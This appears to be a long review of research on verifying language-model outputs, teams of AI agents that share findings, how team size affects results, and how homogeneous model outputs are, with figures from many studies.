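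Tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. In one of Stroebl and colleagues' examples, a program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also converted them to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Tests can also reject good programs. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 competitive programming problems, and for 35 of the problems, some correct solutions failed the tests.

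Better models write fewer wrong programs, but their wrong programs are harder to catch. Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna 7B, a weak model, passed HumanEval's tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, which concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong. For example, if a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 12% of its passing programs are wrong.

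For tasks without tests, developers can train a model to score answers. *Best-of-N* sampling makes N attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. The top score tends to rise with N, but a higher score doesn't always mean a right answer. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts at hard problems raised coverage from 60% to 69%, while the accuracy of the scorer's choice stayed at 38%.

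A scorer that works well in one subject may fail in another. Iyengar tested a score that combines several weaker verifiers. On competition mathematics, the answers it ranked highest were right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers approved by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it reached about 43%, compared with 46–49% for a single judge.

Judge models can check almost any kind of answer, but they tend to be lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which a judge model passed 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. At those rates, an answer that passed the check in the earlier example would be right only 22% of the time.

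Adding judges helps only if most of them see the error. In Iyengar's mathematics data, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. A majority vote of nine judge calls did no better than one call on this data, because it approved more wrong answers as well as more right ones. On GPQA, where the judges disagreed more usefully, nine calls added 1.2 to 4.8 points.

### Checkers that share the generator's errors

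A verifier's average error rate doesn't show which wrong answers it accepts. On the same question, where 10% of answers are right and 40% give the common wrong answer, suppose the verifier accepts both of these and rejects all the scattered wrong answers. It accepts the common wrong answer because it makes the same mistake as the model that wrote it. This verifier rejects more than half of all wrong answers, yet only 20% of the answers that pass are right. Repeating the check doesn't help, and a vote among the passing answers picks the wrong one.

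A second instance of the same model is likely to be this kind of verifier. Whatever leads the model to make the common error may also lead it to accept that error when checking an answer. It will then mostly catch occasional slips, many of which a vote would have removed anyway. The overlap in errors is only partial, though, since the critics in Elasky and colleagues' debates caught many of their own model's mistakes.

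Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested how much a verifier helps, using 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured the gain as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most when a model from another family checked them. The gain was smaller when the two models gave more similar answers. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

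Shared errors may not be the only reason. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already rechecked their work in 96% and 73% of their answers, respectively, so a separate check had less left to catch. A strong model also has fewer errors to find in its own answers than in those of weaker models.

A lenient verifier accepts many wrong answers no matter which model wrote them, as *Verification Mirage* (2026) points out, so a fair test has to compare how often a model accepts its own errors with how often it accepts other models' errors. Even this comparison can mislead. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at spotting errors in its own mathematics than in that of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot.

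The evidence that a second model makes a better reviewer is still thin. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by a fresh instance of Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, which may just be the better reviewer. Planted errors are also a poor test of shared blind spots, because Claude did not make them.

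### Auditing where the reasoning diverges

A checker may do better if it compares attempts at the point where they part ways. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, describe a system of this kind called AgentAuditor:

1. A program splits each instance's reasoning into steps.
2. It merges steps with similar meanings, which produces a tree. Instances share a branch until their reasoning differs.
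3. At each fork, a model called the auditor reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the better-supported branch.
4. The answer at the end of the chosen path becomes the group's answer.

In one example, most instances gave the same wrong answer to a question about sharing pizzas. The auditor rejected one branch for mixing up pizzas of different sizes and another for counting a person who wasn't in the question.

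Models often favour the majority's view, so the researchers trained the auditor on forks where the more popular branch was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Across four ways of organising a group and four benchmarks, the system beat a majority vote by about 3.2 points on average. On school mathematics (GSM8K), when the majority was wrong but at least one instance was right, the system found the right answer 65% of the time. It kept 97% of the majority's correct answers.

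The paper also reports that an ordinary judge reading the full answers recovered only 6.7% of those minority answers. That figure is doubtful because, together with the judge's 89.6% on questions the majority got right, it implies an overall score below 78%, but the judge scored about 83% in the paper's main results.

The experiments used small models, and the gain was smaller for stronger models. On GSM8K it was 3.3 to 4.1 points for a Llama model with 3 billion weights and 0.4 to 0.7 points for Qwen 7B, which already scored about 93% with a vote. The audit also works only where instances disagree. If every instance makes the same mistake, the tree has no fork at that step and the auditor never checks it.

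## Teams that divide the search and share findings

An audit compares finished attempts, so one instance's discoveries can't help another while it is working. Other systems let instances share findings as they work. This matters most for *agents*, instances that can act as well as write. An agent can run a program, search files or make a move in a game, then use the result to decide what to do next.

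### Copies that see different results

Two copies of a model with the same prompt have little new information to share until they start to act. Suppose two agents are trying to speed up a program. One rewrites a loop and measures no improvement, while the other changes how the program stores its data and finds that it runs twice as fast. Neither result was in the prompt or the weights, so each agent gives the other new evidence by reporting what it measured.

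Given enough time, one agent could run both experiments itself. A team mainly gets to the same evidence sooner, and how much sooner depends on the task. *Amdahl's law*, a standard result in computing, gives the limit. If s workers can divide a share p of the work and the rest has to happen in order, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, five workers can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one if they can divide 90% of the work, 1.7 times as fast if they can divide half of it, and 1.2 times as fast if they can divide 20%. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues tested the law on coding projects with 20 subtasks, which they assigned in advance to teams of one to five identical agents. Projects with more independent subtasks gained more speed, and highly sequential ones gained almost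 none. On the most divisible projects, teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell well short of the limit, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's shortfall could have been noise.

### A shared log with scores

On harder problems, nobody knows in advance how to divide the work. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, studied teams that had to work this out for themselves. All the agents in a team ran the same model with the same instructions, and none was in charge. They shared a set of files and followed these rules:

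- Each agent claims a numbered slot and declares an approach that differs from those already claimed.
- Agents post their results to a shared log, including failures, with evidence that others can check.
- An agent adopts another's approach only if it has scored clearly better, and even then keeps one variation of its own.

The first rule preserves variety, and the last makes it harder for a persuasive but mistaken member to mislead the others, as can happen in discussions without scores.

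The main test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. Each game has six to ten levels. Park and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 games and limited each agent to a fixed number of actions per level. They counted a game as solved if at least one agent cleared every level.

| | Games solved | Independent agents needed to match the team |
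|---|---|---|
| Best of three independent agents | 1.4% | |
| Team of three | 4.6% | 13 |
| Best of five independent agents | 2.2% | |
| Team of five | 8.0% | 33 |

Most of the gain came from two games, FT09 and LP85. Teams of five solved FT09 in all 20 trials and LP85 in 13 of 20. Lone agents, in 64 runs per game, solved FT09 six times and never solved LP85. Teams solved two more games 20% and 15% of the time, and the published percentages imply that lone agents solved each of these once. Teams never solved the remaining 21 games.

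The figure of 33 agents depends heavily on those two single successes. Without them, the independent agents could have solved only FT09, and adding more agents would never have matched the team. A few more successes would have brought the figure far below 33. The LP85 result is firmer evidence that communication helped, since 13 successes in 20 trials against none in 64 is very unlikely to be luck.

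A team of five wrote almost twice as many tokens as five independent agents, but it took 33 independent agents to match the team, and they wrote 4.9 times as many tokens as it did. Communication held the team back at first, and the independent agents were ahead until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens.

On two games where teams did well, Park and colleagues also gave one agent five times the usual allowance of actions, which matched the team's total. On a game called SB26, the team reached the end in 15% of trials, the best of five independent agents in about 8%, and the single agent in none. But when five agents had to share one agent's normal allowance, the team did worse than a single agent. Each member apparently needs enough actions to discover something before sharing can help.

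Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily on ARC-AGI-3, so using a better model is now the simpler way to solve these games. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it left room to measure a difference.

Teams also set records on two problems where agents could score every attempt. In the first, agents wrote a program to pack irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. Twenty teams of three Sonnet agents and 60 lone agents each had three hours. The best team's program filled 94.5% of the rectangle on average, compared with 88.3% for the best lone agent's and 89.4% for the previous record.

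The winning team's log shows how its members built on one another's work. One agent suggested putting each tile where it would touch the most filled cells, but its program was slow and barely raised the score. A second agent read the description in the log, wrote a faster program without looking at the first agent's code, and raised the score above 90%. A third improved the rule by also counting contact with the walls of the rectangle.

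In the second problem, agents had 96 hours to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents wrote one in 1,957 bytes. The best of four independent agents needed 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution is 2,461 bytes.

### Passing progress on

Park and colleagues explain these gains with a simple model in which a task consists of several improvements that have to come in order. An independent agent has to find all of them itself. In a team, whoever finds the next improvement first passes it on, and everyone continues from there. Here is an example with two agents:

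| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent alone | 1 hour | 6 hours | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Second agent alone | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 9 hours |
| Team | 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 hours | 5 hours |

The advantage of sharing findings grows with the number of stages. Suppose a task has ten stages, each stage takes one agent an hour on average, and the chance of a breakthrough is the same at every moment. One agent finishes within five hours about 3% of the time, and at least one of five independent agents does so about 15% of the time. A team of five that shares each breakthrough almost always finishes in that time. But if all five members search in the same way after each breakthrough, the team's chance is only about 3%, the same as one agent's.

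The model assumes that agents can share progress with no overhead and that a reliable score shows when an agent has made progress. With only one stage, a team has no advantage over independent agents. Park and colleagues think this helps explain their result on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks whose official tests run only after the agents have finished. A single Sonnet 4.6 agent solved 52.5% of the tasks, and a team of two solved 60.7%. When two agents worked independently, at least one succeeded on 62.4% of the tasks.

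That difference is only one or two tasks, and there were only two team trials. The comparison also favours the independent agents, because they are scored on whichever of their two results does better on the tests, while the team submits only one.

### A hundred agents in teams of different sizes

The packing test compared 60 lone agents with 20 teams of three, so it partly tested how to group a fixed number of agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues studied this question directly in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), using 12 automatically scored tasks such as writing fast programs for graphics chips, completing formal proofs and locating a source of groundwater pollution. The agents ran Qwen3.8-27B, usually for 12 hours. Team members shared a forum and had no assigned roles, and a team's score was its best member's result.

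When Wang and colleagues split 100 agents into ten teams of ten, the best team beat the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. It also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where they ran one.

A formula for the expected best score helps to explain this. Suppose the scores of one kind of attempt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each score is then μ + σZ, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, and the best of N scores is μ plus σ times the largest of N draws. The largest draw usually falls near the level u that one draw in N exceeds. For high levels, the chance of exceeding u shrinks roughly as e^(−u²/2). Setting this equal to 1/N gives u = √(2 ln N), so

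expected best score ≈ μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

A budget of B agents can be split into N = B/k teams of size k. Larger teams may have a higher mean score, but there are fewer of them to choose from. If scores are normally distributed, the expected best of N is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, though this approximation is rough when N is small. For 100 attempts, it gives 3.03, while the exact figure is 2.51. For ten attempts, it gives 2.15, while the exact figure is 1.54.

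Moving from 100 attempts to ten lowers the expected best score by about one standard deviation. Teams of ten therefore make up for the loss if they average at least one standard deviation more than lone agents and their scores vary as much as lone agents' scores do. A single team of 100 produces only one result, so it gets no benefit from selection and would have to average 1.54 standard deviations more than a team of ten to match the best of ten such teams.

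In a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, lone agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula predicts these best scores:

- 100 lone agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7 (the measured figure was 81.5)
- ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1 (the measured figure was 95.1)

A single team of 100 would have needed an average of about 92 to keep up. But teams of 100 scored lower on average than teams of 64 on all four tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that members of large teams copy one another until they all pursue the same solution. In one smaller team, six of eight members resubmitted a teammate's new best result within ten minutes. The forum may also have contributed, since its index showed the largest teams only the newest posts and unread ones. Each of these very large teams had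 only one or two runs.

The best team size varied between tasks, as the network task and one of the graphics chip tasks show:

| How 100 agents worked | Network task (points) | Chip task (runs per millisecond) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 81.5 | 11.8 |
| Twenty teams of 5 | 77.6 | 13.9 |
| Ten teams of 10 | 95.1 | 16.5 |
| Two teams of 50 | 100.0 | 14.5 |

### Where the formula fails

The formula predicted whether teams of ten would beat lone agents on 9 of the 12 tasks. On the other three, it predicted a loss and the teams won:

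| Task | Predicted gain from teams | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dabic Gravity Inversion (mapping rock density) | −1.4% | +4.6% |
| Ad Placement Optimization (arranging rectangles) | −28.0% | +0.7% |
| Multiscale Cantilever (designing a stiff beam) | −17.5% | +1.7% |

The formula fails on the ad placement task. Lone agents averaged 62.0 with a standard deviation of 17.9, so it predicts that the best of 100 will score 107 on a test with a maximum of 100. The real figure was 77.3. Most of the spread came from runs that failed badly, but the formula assumes a normal distribution, which is symmetrical, so it predicts successes as extreme as the failures. On the chip task in the table above, the formula correctly predicted a gain, but of 0.8% rather than the actual 39.8%, because the lone agents' scores clustered just below a ceiling.

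One formal proof task, Carleson, greatly raises the average results. With a budget of 100 agents, teams of ten scored 27% higher than lone agents on average across all 12 tasks, but only 12% higher without Carleson, where the gain was 188%. With a budget of ten agents, one team beat ten lone agents by 10% on average, but by only 3% without Carleson. Each task had only ten or eleven team runs, so the "best of ten teams" is often the highest score of any team and can depend on one lucky run.

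Some of the gain from a very small team may not come from communication. On the network task, two agents who shared a forum for six hours averaged 57.4 points, while the better of two independent agents averaged 57.6. Both did better than one agent working for 12 hours (52.7).

The advantage was also smaller when Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A team can add little when a model already does well alone. Teams led clearly at every budget on two tasks, and on a third their lead shrank from 11% with ten agents to 2% with 100. On the other five, lone agents matched or slightly beat teams at some or all budgets.

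### The effect of a manager

Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the forum with a manager, an agent that assigned work to the others and collected their reports. On three tasks, including the network task, these teams did worse than both teams with a forum and lone agents at every budget. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while teams with a forum averaged 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could not read one another's findings. Because the experiment added a manager and removed the forum at the same time, it doesn't show whether a manager would still harm a team that kept its forum.

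Teams with a manager did better in some of the experiments in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using up to nine models per benchmark, for a total of 260 combinations. The single agent could take as many steps as a whole team. The table shows the single agent's success rate and the relative change when the same models worked as peers or under a manager.

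| Task | Single agent | Peers who discuss | Team with a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

Over all teams and tasks, the average change from using a team instead of a single agent was −0.3%. Financial questions divide easily, since one agent can read company filings while another looks at the news. But making an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, placed the materials and made it. A managed team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third make the wall, although the first two jobs were hardly necessary. The agents' messages to each other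 took up steps that a single agent could have used for the task.

The largest loss in the study, 70%, came from independent agents on the Minecraft task. A program joined these agents' outputs together without a vote or a check to choose between them, so the result does not mean that repeated attempts are harmful.

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is a useful warning that teams have less to gain when a single agent is already strong, but the exact threshold is doubtful. They calculated it by dividing one estimated effect by another, and the first is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The data also include exceptions. A team of peers did better than a single agent that already completed 63% of the office tasks, and using a manager reduced success by 19% on Terminal-Bench, where a single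 agent solved only 34%.

### One instance playing every role

In many systems, the members of a team run the same model and differ only in their instructions, such as to plan, write or review. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that one instance can imitate such a team by taking each role in turn within a single conversation. The proof relies on these conditions:

- Tools always return the same result for the same input.
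- The choice of who acts next depends only on the conversation so far and the results from tools.
- The model chooses tokens by a fixed rule, or the team and its imitation use the same random numbers.

At the first step, the single instance has the same weights, instructions and text as the team member it is imitating, so it is as likely as that member to produce any given response. After the same response, both conversations continue from the same text, so this holds at every later step.

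In tests with GPT-4o-mini on six benchmarks, a single instance imitating a team usually came close to the team's score. One automatically designed team scored 93.0% on school mathematics, and a single instance using the same steps scored 93.3%. The estimated cost fell from $0.62 to $0.39 because a single conversation can reuse earlier calculations instead of processing the same text again for each member. With another team design, switching to a single instance lowered the score on questions that require linking several facts from 72.1% to 68.4%.

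The proposition applies to teams whose members take turns and all see the same history. But agents that share a forum work at the same time, and each fills its context with its own experiments. One instance could do their work in sequence, but it would take much longer and might not fit all the results into its context.

Splitting a task into roles doesn't give the members different evidence either. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, all running the same small model, Qwen2.5 7B. An automatic search improved each system's prompts, using the same number of model calls for both. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks. The team gained no clear advantage even though it used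 1.8 times as many calls during the test.

The search left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, and their advice seldom improved what the executor did. On a simulated shopping task, the team scored lower than the single agent (0.185 against 0.245), though the difference could be due to chance. Dylan and colleagues used only one weak model, and 134 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of several points. Their result doesn't contradict the gains from shared logs, because the planner and critic saw the same events as the executor and ran no experiments of their own.

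### Limits on larger groups

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, developed a theory of when a group can beat one instance that spends the same total budget. It takes account of these limits:

- **Context.** An instance can read only so much text. If it has room for 100,000 tokens and each message takes 2,000, it can combine at most 50 messages.
- **Communication.** A short message leaves out part of what its sender knows, and the reader may misunderstand it.
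- **Independence.** Similar instances often make the same errors.

Because context is limited, a large group needs layers. For example, instances can vote in groups of three, pass the results to another layer of groups, and so on until one answer remains. The theory predicts whether accuracy rises or falls from layer to layer.

If each instance answers a yes-or-no question correctly 52% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 53% of the time. The lead over chance grows from two points to about three, a factor of 1.5. If only 80% of that lead survives each time an instance passes on its answer, each layer of voting multiplies the lead by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and accuracy climbs until it levels off. If only 60% survives, the factor is 0.9 and the lead shrinks towards zero, however many instances there are. This sudden change when the factor crosses 1 is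 the *phase transition* in the paper's title.

Shared errors make the factor smaller. If three instances are right or wrong together 40% of the time and independent otherwise, the factor before any loss in communication is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.3.

A factor above 1 is not enough to beat a single instance at equal budget, because each extra layer triples the number of instances. In the best case, tripling the budget multiplies the group's lead by 1.5. The group loses if tripling a single instance's computation would multiply its lead by more than 1.5. The group's lead grows as N^s, where N is the number of instances, and the single instance's lead grows as x^β, where x is its computation. While the leads are small, the group can win only if s is greater than β. For groups of three with no shared errors or lost information, s = ln 1.5 / ln 3 = 0.37.

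Liu and colleagues tested the theory only in simulations that follow its assumptions. They argue that it also fits the pattern of results in the study by Kim and colleagues, but nobody has shown that its measures predict how well real teams of agents will perform. The theory describes groups that combine votes or estimates, whereas a team that can test a result and build on it can correct errors in a way that voting doesn't allow.

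### Anthropic's teams of agents

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes Claude Research, Anthropic's product for finding information, as a system that coordinates several instances of Claude 4. According to Glasp's *Agents as Teammates*, Anthropic's research system beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% in Anthropic's own tests. Research suits a team because different agents can read different sources. But the 90.2% figure doesn't separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computation. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that agents use 15 times as many tokens, but they don't give the baseline.

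Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two searches for security flaws and includes token counts. In one, 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and were free to look anywhere. In the other, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but about half of its finds were outside the core code. The independent agents had to search within that code, where the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw. Part of the team's advantage therefore came from being free to search easier places. The two methods had only 12 finds in common, so using both would have uncovered more flaws than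 either alone.

The team's members could search without depending on one another's work, but building software together was harder. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents write a text-based fantasy game, and all the games were poor. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of code changes that made it into the finished program fell as the team grew, because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes.

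Agents can also fail to share information that would settle a question. In another test, four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so even the best group lost accuracy by splitting up the evidence. Stronger models can still do much better than the small Llama model that failed a similar test.

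Identical agents may not divide a search well without help. When 30 of them started work on the game at the same time, 18 gave their copy of the code the same name. In a different experiment, Anthropic asked agents to work together and each create something impressive. More than half chose either a program that draws images by simulating light or a compiler that can compile its own code. They could have told one another what they were doing, but those with similar projects ran into similar problems. Park and colleagues' rule that each agent must claim a different approach is meant to prevent this. They tested only one set of rules, so it is unclear how much this rule contributed to their teams' success.

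## How alike model outputs are, and why

The Anthropic agents that chose the same projects are an example of *homogenization*, the narrowing of outputs towards the same few responses. Researchers measure it in several ways, each of which matters to a group for a different reason:

- Repetition within one model limits how many ideas a homogeneous group can produce.
- Similarity between models on open-ended prompts limits how many ideas a mixed group can add.
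- Agreement on wrong answers, which Kim, Garg and colleagues measured across some 350 models, limits what a vote can correct.

Two models whose outputs are alike on one measure may differ on another. For example, both may compare time to a river but get different exam questions wrong.

### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much each model repeats itself and how similar different models' answers are. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as a request for a motto, and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1.0.

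An embedding model then converted each response into a vector. The similarity of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. For the 25 models that the paper describes in detail:

- Responses from one model to one request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.
- Responses from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.
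- Responses paired at random from the whole collection had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2.

Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word. In the paper's best-known example, the models wrote metaphors about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the responses formed two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, at temperature 2.0. Even then, 61.2% of pairs of responses from the same model had a similarity above 0.8.

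### A stricter baseline

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and had a language model label what each response compared time to. They labeled 2,150 of the original study's responses, from 43 models, the same way.

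| Time compared to | 15 models | 43 original models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| The second most common choice | 18.4% (a sculptor) | 4.5% (a thief) |
| A weaver or something similar | 13.6% | 3.3% |

Some responses offered several comparisons, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. The labels show one dominant idea and many rare ones, not two clusters. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

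Even with this correction, the responses are still very repetitive. Among responses from the 15 models that gave just one metaphor, 85% used a river. Ten of these responses drawn at random would all be about rivers about 20% of the time. But because some responses use rarer metaphors, a group can find alternatives by sampling more, which would be impossible if the models could produce only two metaphors.

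A second problem is that the baseline used responses to unrelated requests, which share no topic or vocabulary, so any two sensible answers to the same request look similar by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. The original study's figure of 61.2% is about two to three times as high, so some of the effect remains with this stricter baseline.

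Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a crowd of human writers might favour the same metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

The original study also found that the 50 most similar responses to each request came from about eight different models on average. The number would be one if every model had its own ideas, and about 22 if the models were impossible to tell apart. Nobody knows what the number would be for 25 varied human writers.

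Jiang and colleagues concluded from the min-p result that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p has not been shown to affect variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. They reworded the prompt instead, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five rewordings made the responses more varied by most embedding measures. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that could be labelled.

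It is less clear that rewording produced more ideas. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this could be due to chance, and the share of responses the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether quality suffered.

It is well established that model responses are repetitive. Across the 15 models, responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the original result. A model produces the same idea repeatedly, and models from different developers often share that idea. It is still unknown how much more repetitive models are than people answering the same requests.

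### Similar ideas in different words

Embeddings also miss differences that readers notice. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people to rate how similar 90 pairs of responses were in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings for meaning and no significant correlation with the ratings for form. A method that matched individual sentences reached 0.61 for meaning.

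They then compared 18 models using 25 measures, including word choice, grammar and layout. For each measure, they calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

Here D_intra is the average distance between two responses from one model to the same prompt, D_inter is the distance between responses from different models to the same prompt, and D_random is the distance between responses paired at random. N is 1 if responses from different models differ no more than responses from the same model, and 0 if they differ as much as responses paired at random.

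N was 0.91 for embeddings, so switching models made little difference by that measure. It was 0.34 for overlap in exact phrases and about 0.1 for how responses open and close. Different models therefore tend to make similar points in different words, so switching models helps more with varying the prose than with varying the ideas.

Qiu and colleagues also compared releases from five model families between 2024 and 2026. Responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. By the embedding measure, however, the distance between models fell by 10%, though the distance between their individual sentences grew by 9.6%. If the overall trend holds generally, extra copies of a new model will add less variety than copies of an old one did, and mixing models will be more useful. But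 most of the models were small, and their sizes differed from year to year.

This is compatible with the evidence from Goel et al. that models' mistakes become more similar as models improve, because the two studies measured different things. Models can vary more in how they write while still giving the same wrong answers.

### Ideas from people and from models

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, compared people directly with GPT-4o on one task. They asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each and made the same request in 99 separate GPT-4o sessions. They excluded people who spent more than 10% of their time on other screens, because those people might have been using a language model.

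Embeddings can make uniform wording look like uniform ideas. For example, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71 for similarity, while two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37. The study instead used a language model to sort each idea by health goal (9 categories), psychological need (9) and type of product (10), which gives 810 possible combinations.

| Source of about 990 ideas | Combinations covered |
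|---|---|
| 99 people | 209 |
| GPT-4o, temperature 1.0 | 89 |
| GPT-4o, temperature 1.5 | 97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 |

Raising the temperature to 1.5 barely helped, and at 2.0 the text was often too garbled to sort. The newer models covered even fewer combinations than GPT-4o.

Deng and colleagues traced the gap to the first idea in each session. They repeatedly drew ten participants and counted the categories covered by their first ideas alone. Ten identical ideas would cover three categories, one of each kind. On average, people's first ideas covered 14.3 categories, GPT-4o's covered 8.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol's covered 4.2. Separate sessions of GPT-5.6 Sol therefore began with nearly the same idea.

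After the first idea, GPT-4o and a person each added about one new category with every further idea. A crowd has an advantage because its members know different things, while every session of a model draws on the same knowledge.

Different prompts can make up for this. When each GPT-4o session received a randomly chosen persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, the sessions covered as many combinations as people did. Deng and colleagues then added an instruction to draft short titles and revise them to be more distinct before writing out the ideas. With 83 participants in each group, the model covered 240 combinations and people covered 196. A separate group of people who also drafted and revised titles covered 184, so the procedure helped the model but not people.

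The study covers one type of product, and a wider range of ideas is not necessarily better. Wenger and Kenett found a similar gap on standard creativity tests. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that models' answers in their study resembled one another much more than people's did, even after the researchers accounted for differences in structure.

### Groups that develop ideas together

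Discussion can narrow the range of ideas further. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of DeepSeek-V3 instances discuss a research topic and write one proposal. They ran 50 discussions on each of 20 topics for each way of organising a group. They measured variety with the Vendi Score, an effective number of different proposals that is calculated much like Yang and colleagues' K*.

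Groups whose members all played junior researchers scored 8.08, while groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65. Groups with a senior leader produced proposals about as tightly clustered as groups with no roles at all. The experts' proposals scored slightly higher for quality (8.50 against 7.88 out of 10), but the judge was also DeepSeek-V3.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the combination of expertise and hierarchy. Seniority alone doesn't explain it, because senior personas produced *more* varied proposals than junior ones when all members spoke as equals.

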